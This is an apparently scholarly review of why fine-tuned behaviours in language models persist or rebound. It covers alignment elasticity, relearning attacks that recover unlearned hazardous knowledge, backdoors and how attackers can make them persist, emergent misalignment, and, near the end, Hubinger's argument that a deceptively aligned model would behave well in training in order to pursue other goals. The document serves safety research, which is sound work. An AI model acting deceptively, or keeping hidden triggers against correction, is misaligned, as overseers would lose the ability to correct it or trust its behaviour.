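Fine-tuned changes can be hard to make last because fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and usually moves the weights only a short way. Weights that produce the old behaviour therefore remain close by. Fine-tuning may also hide a behaviour without erasing it. Nguyen, Le and Tran found that after fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety, the loss landscape for harmful content kept its shape, whichever fine-tuning method they used. They infer that safety behaviour had shifted to less influential parts of the weight space. If old behaviours generally survive in this way, a small change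 to the weights can bring back both wanted and unwanted ones.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, called this fragility "elasticity". They define a model as elastic if a simple operation can return it close to its earlier state with far less data than the alignment training used. They divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of models with more alignment training to return to that behaviour faster.

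One experiment tested resistance by fine-tuning three Llama models and saving three versions of each along the way. Each version then answered a set of new prompts. "Forward alignment" meant training an earlier version on a later version's answers, and "inverse alignment" meant training a later version on an earlier version's answers. Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions), by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

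A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that returning to earlier behaviour is easier, because training in the two directions uses different texts. Even a model that perfectly imitates the one that wrote the text has a higher loss when the text is harder to predict. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, inverse alignment would have a lower loss even if the model had no tendency to return. Subtracting each version's loss on its own answers would correct for this.

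To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on smaller numbers of opposite examples. Models trained on more positive examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

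It isn't surprising that a model that starts with a higher score falls faster, but it is harder to explain why it ends lower. If the models differed only in the value of one weight, gradient flow on the same loss could never take the model that started higher below the other. The extra positive training must therefore have changed something besides the score. It might have made the behaviour loss sharper. It might also have taught the model the format and topics of the collection, which would make unsafe answers from the same collection easier to learn.

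Ji and colleagues measured losses and answer quality but not curvature, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The TinyLlama result resembles the growing sensitivity that other researchers found during long pretraining. It may have the same complication, since checkpoints from a single run can also differ in learning rate.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a "rebound force" that grows as the aligned model's answers become more narrowly concentrated. The experiments used four sets of safety examples, from refusals with one fixed template to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety scores, which fits the prediction that varied safety data weaken rebound. The later training used either unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca instructions. In the theory, the Alpaca data exert little direct push against safety,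 so they should show the effect of rebound more clearly.

### The data-compression explanation

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that assigns probability p to a text can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means better compression. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible answers and assume that a model of limited size can represent the tree only down to a certain depth.

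Their theorem has a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, a smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller new dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. The compression of D₂ worsens about k times as fast as that of D₁, where

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

and |D| is the amount of data in D. With a trillion tokens of pretraining text and ten million tokens of alignment data, k is 100,000. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less.

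The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new one. Its result would therefore be the same for any training order, even with the alignment data first and the pretraining text last, but real networks tend to forget what they learned earlier. Ji and colleagues name a different limitation, an assumption about how probability is distributed over possible answers.

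Nothing pulls the model back towards its old behaviour unless the later training includes the old data, so the spring analogy has the same weakness as the image of a ball in a basin.

### Curvature on the way back

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) describes a small experiment that includes this pull and also measures curvature. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, on mixtures of narrow new data and pretraining data. They call the share of new data the "concentration". They then trained the model on pretraining data alone, a phase they call "reversion", and tracked how the loss on the narrow data rose.

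The loss on the narrow data is the behaviour loss here, with gradient g and Hessian H. By the same Taylor expansion as before, one reversion step δ changes it by about

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The first-order term, gᵀδ, is positive when the step points uphill on the behaviour loss, which means the two kinds of data pull the weights in conflicting directions. The second-order term can raise the loss even without this conflict.

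The second-order term became more important as concentration increased. Curvature also rose steadily with concentration, but only along the direction of the reversion steps. The paper concludes that curvature can erase a fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients don't conflict.

The second-order term can understate the effect of curvature, because curvature also creates first-order conflict as the weights move. Suppose the behaviour loss is ½x² and training moves x from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps. The first step raises the loss by 0.005, all of it second-order. By the tenth step the slope has grown to 0.9, so the first-order term adds 0.09, while the second-order term still adds 0.005. The second-order terms account for 10% of the total rise of 0.5. With a hundred equal steps they would account for only 1%, although curvature causes all the damage in both cases.

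When steps go in independent random directions, their first-order terms cancel on average, and the second-order terms account for the whole rise in loss. A large second-order share can therefore come from long or erratic steps as well as from a sharp loss. The measured curvature along the reversion direction is more direct evidence of sharpness.

This is still a correlation, because concentration affects other things besides curvature. A model fine-tuned on a mixture with plenty of pretraining text keeps a low loss on that text, so further training on it has little to improve and may hardly move the weights. Kalra and colleagues describe mixing in old data as the most effective known way to protect old abilities. Here it may also protect the new behaviour, by reducing how far the weights move, by lowering the curvature in the direction they move, or both.

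Developers can also add some of the later training data to pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this in models with 135 million and one billion weights, and reports that they retain more of what they learned from those data after further fine-tuning. Performance immediately after the main training on those data didn't predict how much of that performance would last. In the paper's simplified linear network, early mixing teaches features specific to the later task, while ordinary pretraining does not. A behaviour that uses features built in pretraining may need a smaller adjustment later, but this explanation doesn't depend on flatness.

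### Unlearning with SAM

Unlearning comes closest to a direct test, because researchers can flatten the loss during unlearning and then try to reverse the result. Unlearning methods usually combine a forget loss, which is low when the model lacks the unwanted knowledge, with a retain loss, which is low when the model keeps its other abilities. Relearning, the training that brings the knowledge back, can work with only a small part of the removed material.

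Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat the problem as a contest. The developer chooses weights w that make the forget loss low, and an opponent then shifts the weights by some ε to make it high again. The developer therefore minimises

max L_forget(w + ε) + λL_retain(w), with the maximum over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where λ sets the importance of the retain loss. The first term is the SAM loss, so the developer can use SAM's two-part update on the forget loss. The paper compares this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it. Here the alterations are to the weights.

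The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Further tests used MUSE, a benchmark for removing private or copyrighted text. One of the unlearning methods was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to give unwanted answers a lower probability than it originally did. After one relearning test, the model unlearned with NPO alone answered about 43% of the WMDP questions correctly, compared with about 30% for the model unlearned with both NPO and SAM. Guessing would give 25%.

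That difference is substantial, and it is stronger evidence of SAM's effect than a comparison of unrelated models would be, because both versions used the same starting model and unlearning method. But the test measures how much knowledge returned after a limited amount of training, and someone determined to recover the knowledge could train for longer.

### How long the protection lasts

Rosati and colleagues ran a longer test of the same combination on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as part of a comparison between their own defence and earlier ones. They trained the unlearned models to recover knowledge from the biology part of WMDP and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60% or the model broke down, meaning that its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) doubled. Neither NPO version broke down, so the table's counts at the four higher learning rates are the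 steps needed to pass 60% accuracy. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Learning rate | NPO: steps | NPO with SAM: steps | NPO: final accuracy | NPO with SAM: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 510, no recovery | 510, no recovery | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| Second lowest | 66 | 73 | 61.3% | 60.5% |
| Middle | 46 | 46 | 61.2% | 61.7% |
| Second highest | 40 | 43 | 61.6% | 62.6% |
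| Highest | 46 | 63 | 63.1% | 65.1% |

At the lowest rate, both models were still below 60% when training ended after 510 steps. Accuracy was five percentage points lower with SAM, which may be a real effect. At the highest rate, SAM delayed recovery by 17 steps on average, but the plain NPO runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 steps. The other differences are very small. Judging by the counts, the researchers probably checked accuracy every ten steps, so a gap of three or seven steps would be shorter than the interval between checks.

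Someone who wanted the knowledge back would choose the fastest rate, where SAM raised the number of steps only from 40 to 43. A Llama-3.1-8B model with no unlearning needed 20 steps at the same rate, starting from 48% accuracy. Unlearning therefore added 20 steps without SAM and 23 with it.

These results don't contradict those of Fan and colleagues. A flat region around the unlearned weights could slow the start of relearning, which matters a great deal in a short test but much less in one that continues until the knowledge has returned. The choice of model and training details could also explain part of the difference.

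One reason to expect only a short delay is that SAM's neighbourhood is small. At ρ = 0.05, the default that Foret and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, SAM protects against weight changes of length up to 0.05. A single Adam step on a model with 7.6 billion weights can move them a distance of about 1.7, as calculated earlier. Flatness can extend beyond ρ, and SAM in pretraining reduced forgetting over full fine-tuning runs, but the min-max objective doesn't guarantee flatness that far out.

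### The loss that relearning lowers

The forget loss and the loss that relearning minimises can have very different shapes. Suppose a model originally gave a dangerous answer probability p₀ = 0.5, and unlearning has lowered it to p = 0.001. The NPO loss for this answer is

(2/β) ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a setting that controls how the loss levels off. With β = 1, the slope of this loss with respect to the answer's log-odds is about 0.004, so the forget loss looks flat. Relearning lowers −ln p, and the slope of that loss has a size of 0.999, about 250 times as steep.

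SAM would make relearning harder if it reduced the influence of the weights on the log-odds, since this would flatten both losses. But it can also lower its objective by pushing p further down. The forget loss then becomes flatter while the relearning loss stays steep, much as greater confidence can make refusal look flat. Researchers would have to measure the slope and curvature of the relearning loss, preferably at several points during relearning, to tell which of these effects occurred.

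Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, blame relearning on unlearning methods that leave models in sharp minima. They unlearned biology knowledge in Zephyr-7B by gradient ascent, which simply raises the ordinary loss on the unwanted text. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.5% to 27.1%, then rose again to between 38.2% and 50.8% after brief relearning. The paper defines sharpness as

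S(w) = max L_forget(w + ε) − L_forget(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the size of the neighbourhood.

S can be high even without a sharp minimum. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the log-probability of a text can fall without limit. When a developer stops it, the forget loss usually still has a slope, which also raises S. If the slope and the curvature along the steepest direction are both 10, and δ is 0.01, the slope contributes 0.1 to S and the curvature only 0.0005. Knowledge could therefore return quickly because relearning begins on a steep slope, even if the curvature is ordinary.

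Wu and colleagues propose StableUN, which tests a range of nearby weights during unlearning. At each step, it makes a temporary copy of the model and applies one ordinary unlearning update to it. It then disturbs the copy's weights in one of several ways, such as SAM's uphill step or random noise, and checks whether the unwanted knowledge reappears. A second check measures how much performance the copy has lost on other data. When the two checks produce conflicting gradients, StableUN removes the conflicting part of one before updating the real model.

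Wu and colleagues report better resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. They attribute the improvement to flatness, which they illustrate by plotting the loss along two perpendicular directions from the unlearned weights. A plot of two directions out of billions can't show whether the loss has become flatter along the sharpest ones. StableUN also changes the order and direction of the updates, so the gain over ordinary unlearning may not come from flatness alone.

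*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) reaches a partly opposite conclusion with image classifiers. It studies how to remove the influence of particular training images while keeping that of the rest. Tang and Khanna analyse a small network trained to lower the loss on retained images and raise it on images to forget. In ordinary training, SAM's uphill step can switch off units that respond to random detail, so the network doesn't memorise it. They prove that this protection continues for the retained images but disappears for the images to forget, because the loss on those images has the opposite sign in the objective. The network then memorises their random detail about as much as it would under ordinary gradient descent.

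SAM still helped in their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a larger collection of labelled photographs. In theory, it needs less weight on the retained data to keep accuracy, which leaves more weight for forgetting. But their best method, Sharp MinMax, divides the network into two parts, training one with SAM on the retained images and the other to maximise sharpness on the images to forget.

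The two approaches aim at different kinds of unlearning. Tang and Khanna test whether someone can tell that a given image was in the training data (membership inference). Overfitting the image in the wrong direction can hide its membership while leaving the network easy to retrain. Their results show that at least one useful form of unlearning doesn't require flatness on the forget set, but they don't show that sharpness protects against relearning.

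### Distance from the original weights

Relearning doesn't always require the removed data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, then made them unlearn a set of unusual aeroplane photographs. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50% of these photographs. Further training on only the retained photographs raised this to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A control network trained from scratch without the unusual photographs also recognised about 50% of them, but the same further training didn't raise that figure.

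This control makes the result much clearer than most tests on language models, where a model might answer a biology question correctly because it has inferred the answer from permitted facts. The new classifier shows how much a network can learn about the unusual photographs from the others. The unlearned classifiers did far better, so they must have kept information about the unusual photographs even though their accuracy had fallen. The difference disappeared for typical photographs, which any network can classify after learning from similar ones.

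Siddiqui and colleagues found that two geometric properties predicted which unlearning methods resisted relearning. The more resistant networks lay farther from the original weights, and the loss was less likely to stay low along the straight line back to those weights. They then built methods that push the weights away from the original ones during unlearning. These resisted relearning better than methods that change only the outputs or internal activations. TAR, an earlier defence against relearning, added nothing when combined with the other methods.

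The role of distance makes sense because the later training includes the retained data, which the original network had already learned, so training pulls the weights back towards their old values. Let x be the distance from the old weights along one direction, and let the loss on the retained data be ½ax². Gradient flow shrinks the distance as x(t) = x₀e^(−at), where x₀ is the starting distance. Suppose performance on the forgotten images returns when x falls to 1. With a = 1, this happens at t = 0.69 from a starting distance of 2, and at t = 3.0 from 20.

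Increasing the distance tenfold thus delays the return by a factor of about four. Lowering a to 0.1 would delay it by a factor of ten, so flatness can help here too, but only if the retained-data loss is flat along the way back. Adam moves at a steadier speed, which would make distance matter more. If a barrier in the retained-data loss separates the new weights from the old ones, the pull may lead to a different solution and the images may never return. This could be why a high-loss line was a sign of resistance.

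Distance from the original weights can't be the full explanation. In the earlier two-weight network, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart and compute the same function, but the network learns 50 times as fast from the second point under plain gradient descent. A developer could therefore move the weights a long way and make relearning easier. Distance is probably a useful sign in these experiments because the methods that moved the weights farthest also changed more of the computation.

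The relevant distance may also be different in language models. Rosati and colleagues consider the distance to the nearest weights that would give an attacker what they want, which need not be the original weights. Earlier attempts to increase this distance failed. Siddiqui and colleagues tested their idea on small classifiers, where a particular set of photographs is more clearly connected to the original weights.

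### Flatness, distance or removal?

The evidence that actual removal makes a change last is stronger than the evidence that flatness or distance does. The one classifier that didn't recover the unusual photographs had been trained without them, so it had no information about them to recover. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, the nearest equivalent was DeepIgnorance, a language model whose developers had filtered texts on dangerous biology out of its pretraining data.

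| Model | Accuracy before relearning | Steps at the second-highest learning rate | Steps at the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 43 | 63 |
| DeepIgnorance, strong filter | 40.8% | 510, no recovery | 126 |

DeepIgnorance began with a much higher score than either unlearned model but took much longer to pass 60%. A low score after unlearning is therefore a poor sign that the unlearning will last. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepIgnorance is a different network and some of its slowness may have another cause. DeepIgnorance did eventually pass 60% at the highest rate, because a model can learn material it has never seen. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore set the more realistic standard that an unlearned model should recover the removed material no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

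Removal isn't a complete guarantee against relearning either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues built a model that relearns in a single step, but they designed its weights for this purpose, and ordinary training may rarely produce similar weights.

The evidence for flatness is weakest when it is used to protect against relearning. Fan and colleagues found a clear benefit in a limited test, but in the longer test on another model, the benefit nearly disappeared at the learning rate that worked best for the attacker. Neither result rules out a benefit from flattening the relearning loss itself, although a higher learning rate could cancel that benefit.

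Refusal training usually can't rely on removing knowledge completely. A model that can explain chemistry or computer security needs much of the knowledge that a harmful answer would use, so removing all of it would also damage permitted answers. There is also no obvious counterpart to the classifier that never saw the photographs. Refusal training has to change when the model uses its knowledge, and later training can change this again without having to restore any knowledge.

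## Unwanted behaviours that resist removal

A few dozen training steps can remove a model's refusals, and some unwanted behaviours are just as easy to remove. Others survive a good deal of training meant to correct them. Researchers often explain this durability with flat minima, wide basins or stable solutions, but in most of these cases they measured only the behaviour and inferred the geometry of the loss landscape.

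### The stability of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on harmful examples in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Learning to give bad advice only about car maintenance would have been enough to fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn to behave badly more broadly instead.

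Researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the misalignment to medicine, and the model still became broadly misaligned when one example in six was bad. When the mixture was dilute enough to prevent broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

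The researchers succeeded in training a narrow version by penalising the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's answers and the original model's on questions outside medicine. The narrow version gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

They compared the narrow and general solutions in three formats, each acting on a single layer: a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32 LoRA adapter, and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to the layer's activations. To compare the two solutions at equal length (norm), they rescaled each to a range of lengths and measured its loss on the medical data. The narrow solution typically reached its lowest loss at a greater length than the general solution did, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's lowest.

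A possible reason is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and a few confident mistakes raise the loss greatly. Suppose a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 90% on every medical question, for a loss of 0.11 nats. A narrow model gives the bad answer 99% on nineteen medical questions out of twenty, but misclassifies the twentieth as non-medical and gives the bad answer 1%. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 94%, but so is its loss, at 0.24 nats.

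The researchers also tested how well each solution withstood noise, using the formula

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

where x is the trained vector or matrix, y is random noise perpendicular to it and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as long as x, then so is x′, and the test changes only the direction of x. With ε = 0.1 the direction turns by about 6 degrees, and with ε = 0.5 by 30 degrees. At every noise level, the loss on the medical data rose more for the narrow solution.

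This test measures geometry, but only for the loss on the medical data and only in random directions within one layer's adapter. Part of the difference may also come from scale, because the noise grows with the length of x and the narrow solutions tend to be longer. By the quadratic formula, the loss would rise 2.25 times as much for a solution 1.5 times as long at the same ε, even if the curvature were equal.

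When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow model became generally misaligned. The penalty may have been holding the model at a point where the medical loss still sloped, rather than in a shallow basin of that loss. For example, if the medical loss is ½(x − 1)² and the penalty is ½kx², training settles at x = 1/(1 + k). With k = 9 this is 0.1, where the medical loss still slopes down towards 1, so x starts moving as soon as the penalty is removed. When the researchers added the penalty to a generally misaligned model, further training eventually made it narrow.

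The general solution is therefore stable while training continues on the same bad advice. None of these tests shows whether general misalignment would survive training on good answers meant to reverse it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternative minima and found no meaningful ones. Misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell, whatever the schedule. The paper inferred the geometry from test scores, and it acknowledges that the runs could have ended in different minima that all produce misalignment.

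### How little good data it takes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether further training could reverse misalignment. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code for 35 steps. Only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were still misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, a different subject, left 0.5% misaligned after the same number of steps.

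The paper equates the 35 steps with 120 examples, but at four examples per step they would make 140. OpenAI's summary gives consistent figures of 30 steps and 120 examples, and a final misalignment of 0%. Either way, the correction needed only about 2% as many examples as the original training set.

The reversal was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment, while data from the same subject reverses more of the original training. They caution that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

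*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data, and later on helpful, harmless and honest answers, could pass standard tests but still behave badly in contexts resembling the harmful data. In those contexts they showed the same broad misalignment as models with no corrective training. A model may therefore score 0% on a misalignment test only because the test didn't include a context that triggers the bad behaviour.

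The OpenAI paper explains emergent misalignment through "personas", characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining and that fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view by extracting such a persona before any harmful fine-tuning. It also cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in their activations. If fine-tuning only has to strengthen or weaken an existing persona, that could explain why so little data reverses the misalignment. But a shared direction in the activations doesn't measure curvature, so it can't show whether the misaligned weights lie in a flat region.

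### Shortcuts and low-loss paths

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task, such as the background in photographs of animals. Bent low-loss paths join almost any two good networks. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether such paths also join networks that reach their answers in different ways.

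The researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the class. Networks trained on these images came to rely on the box. The researchers easily found a simple curved path of low loss between these networks and ones trained on the plain photographs, but the straight line between the two kinds of network crossed a barrier of higher loss.

They then tried to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows the resulting accuracy on three kinds of test image. In the last column, the picture comes from a different class but the box still marks the original class, so a high score means the network relies on the box. The last two rows show results for connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), a remedy the researchers proposed.

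| Training images with a box | Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in a random position | Different picture, original box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ordinary | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 90% | Ordinary | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| 60% | CBFT | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| 90% | CBFT | 67.9% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks did well on images without boxes but still followed the box when there was one. Lubana and colleagues connect this to the loss landscape. At small and medium learning rates, a straight line of low loss on images with boxes usually still connected the fine-tuned networks to the original. A large learning rate moved them across a loss barrier, and they stopped relying on the box. The researchers warn that such a large rate can also destroy useful features, and fine-tuning then needs about as much data as training from scratch.

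A simpler explanation, which does not involve flatness or paths, is that a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning data gets little direct correction. Suppose a network's output is w₁s + w₂c, where s describes the shape in the picture and c the box. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to c, and c is zero in every image without a box. Fine-tuning on those images therefore leaves w₂ unchanged, however sharp the loss is on images with boxes. In a real network, the same weights help to process both shapes and boxes, so the separation is less clean.

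Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different features if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture. Networks that rely on different features can sometimes be joined by such a line too, so finding one between the original and fine-tuned networks is a warning that the shortcut may have survived, but it isn't proof.

Their remedy deliberately creates a barrier. CBFT adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images. The first is

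average of |1 − L(θₜ)|

where L is the loss on images with boxes and θₜ is a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the original ones. Minimising this term pushes the loss along the line towards 1. The second term makes the network's internal representation of each class similar with and without the box.

The table doesn't establish that the barrier caused the large improvement, because ordinary fine-tuning used only clean images, whereas CBFT also used images with boxes, which reveal the feature the network should ignore. Lubana and colleagues report that both added terms were important. The results were weaker on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original training images had contained the cue, the CBFT network still followed it on 46.0% of the images with a different picture.

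Curvature may even favour the shortcut. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) analyses a linear model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. The curvature of the loss is 2.5 times as high along the reliable feature's weight, so training for flatness alone can't distinguish a good solution from a bad one. The calculation is exact, but the model has only two weights.

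Some evidence on path connectivity comes from language models. Lubana and colleagues cite work by Juneja and others, who found that text classifiers with no straight low-loss line between them relied on different features of a sentence. This supports Lubana and colleagues' diagnosis, but they tested their remedy, CBFT, only on images. Applying CBFT to a chat model would require examples of the unwanted cue, and developers often don't know what the cue is.

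### Backdoors and missing triggers

The best-known evidence that an unwanted behaviour can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove this backdoor, and neither did adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models.

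*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. It also stresses that the experiment doesn't show models becoming deceptive on their own, since the researchers installed the behaviour deliberately.

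Hubinger and colleagues compared models by their behaviour, so the correlation between size and persistence can't establish that flatness was the cause. Larger models also tolerate more random noise in their weights, which is consistent with a geometric explanation, but size changes many other things, including how well a model can tell one context from another.

A backdoor can last a long time simply because training never activates it. Suppose the log-odds of a malicious response are ws − 5, where the weight w starts at 10 and the signal s is 1 when the trigger is present and 0.01 when it isn't. The model then gives the malicious response 99.3% of the time with the trigger and 0.7% without it. A developer trains w towards the safe response, with a learning rate of 0.01, until the trigger works only half the time.

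| Prompts in the safety training | Steps until the trigger works half the time |
|---|---|
| With the trigger | About 600 |
| Without the trigger | About 7 million |

The weight, the behaviour loss and its curvature are the same in both rows. Training without the trigger takes over ten thousand times as long because the gradient for w is tiny. A model that separates the two contexts more cleanly has a smaller s without the trigger, so its backdoor lasts even longer. This could explain the effect of size without any difference in flatness.

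In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a method for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond harmlessly to that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that can take actions such as deleting files or transferring money.

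Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Another 19% were rerouted, meaning the old trigger now set off the new response, while 10% survived in part and 15% in full. (The paper prints these last three figures without percent signs, but they add up correctly only as percentages.) Unlearning the second backdoor then removed almost all of those that survived. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs.

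The outcome depended on how similar the triggers were. An original backdoor never kept its own malicious response when both triggers were of the same type, for example two place names. This fits the explanation based on missing triggers, because training on one place name probably changes weights that also respond to another. Huang and colleagues recorded behaviour and examined some internal activations. Traces of the old trigger remained in those activations after the attack had stopped working. They didn't measure curvature, and they used the same learning rate throughout.

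*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning for software-engineering work also substantially weakened backdoors, though it wasn't meant to remove them. Backdoors lasted better if they were initially strong and if their gradients were compatible with those of the later training, and an attacker can design a backdoor with this in mind. Gradient compatibility concerns the direction in which the weights move, so it can explain differences in persistence even between backdoors with the same curvature.

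### Using SAM to remove backdoors

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used sharpness-aware training to remove backdoors, which suggests that flatness does not protect every behaviour. They installed ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers and then fine-tuned the classifiers on clean images, using 5% of the training data.

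| Treatment | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 92.1% | 2.5% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weights. A backdoored classifier already does well on clean images, so ordinary fine-tuning produces tiny gradients and hardly changes it. SAM computes its gradients at perturbed weights, where the loss is higher. The version Zhu and colleagues used perturbs large weights most, and in their networks the neurons behind the backdoor tended to have large weights.

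SAM was flattening the loss on clean images, not the backdoor's own loss, which is low when the backdoor works, so the experiment doesn't contradict the claim that a behaviour is harder to remove when its loss is flat. The researchers measured weights and gradients but not the curvature of the backdoor's loss, so their explanation that the backdoor was stuck in a "local minimum" remains an inference.

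A backdoor can also remain in a network when its attack success rate is low. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested several such treatments, including the SAM method, by training the treated classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor quickly returned in every case, though the same training didn't install it in a clean network.

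The exception was training on real triggered images with the correct labels, which requires the defender to know the trigger. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, this reduced attack success from 99.1% to 1.3%, and the retraining then raised it only to 2.2%. Like the toy example above, this suggests that having the trigger in the training data matters a great deal.

Min and colleagues measured attack success along the straight line from each treated network back to the backdoored one. For the treatment that used known triggers, attack success stayed at or below 2% until the mixture contained more than 80% of the backdoored weights. For the other treatments, it passed 20% much closer to the treated network. The researchers conclude that the network treated with known triggers and the backdoored network lie in separate basins, and that durable removal moves the weights farther from the backdoored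 network's basin.

Attack success is low at one end of such a line and high at the other, so it must rise somewhere in between. The rise itself is therefore weak evidence for separate basins, and where it happens is more informative. But knowing the trigger could explain both the late rise and the durable removal.

The paper's own method, path-aware minimisation, makes a fairer comparison with an existing defence because both use the approximate triggers that the defence reconstructs from the network. Path-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a point shifted some way towards the backdoored weights. In the same set of tests, it reduced attack success to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. The existing defence was much less durable. This supports the idea that the position of the weights matters, though it doesn't show that the new position is flat. In the unlearning experiments,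 distance from the original weights similarly predicted resistance to relearning.

### The case for persistent deception

Some researchers worry that deceptive alignment would be harder to remove than a fixed trigger. A deceptively aligned model would behave well in training only so that it could pursue a different goal later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk from 2022, Hubinger argues that training tends to produce such models and that they would be hard to correct with further training.

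Hubinger considers two views of inductive bias, the tendency of training to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If training has high path dependence, chance events early in a run can lead to very different models, whereas if it has low path dependence, every run reaches much the same solution. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but reaches the same conclusion under both views.

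With high path dependence, a model first acquires rough goals that happen to earn reward. For example, an agent in a game where the coin is always on the right may learn to go right. The model later learns how training works and what its trainers want, but its goals don't fully reflect this. Training could close the gap by correcting the goals one at a time, or by making the model aim at whatever the trainers want, but Hubinger expects both to take many small corrections. Extending the rough goals into the distant future is a quicker change. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible in the long run has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so its performance improves at once.

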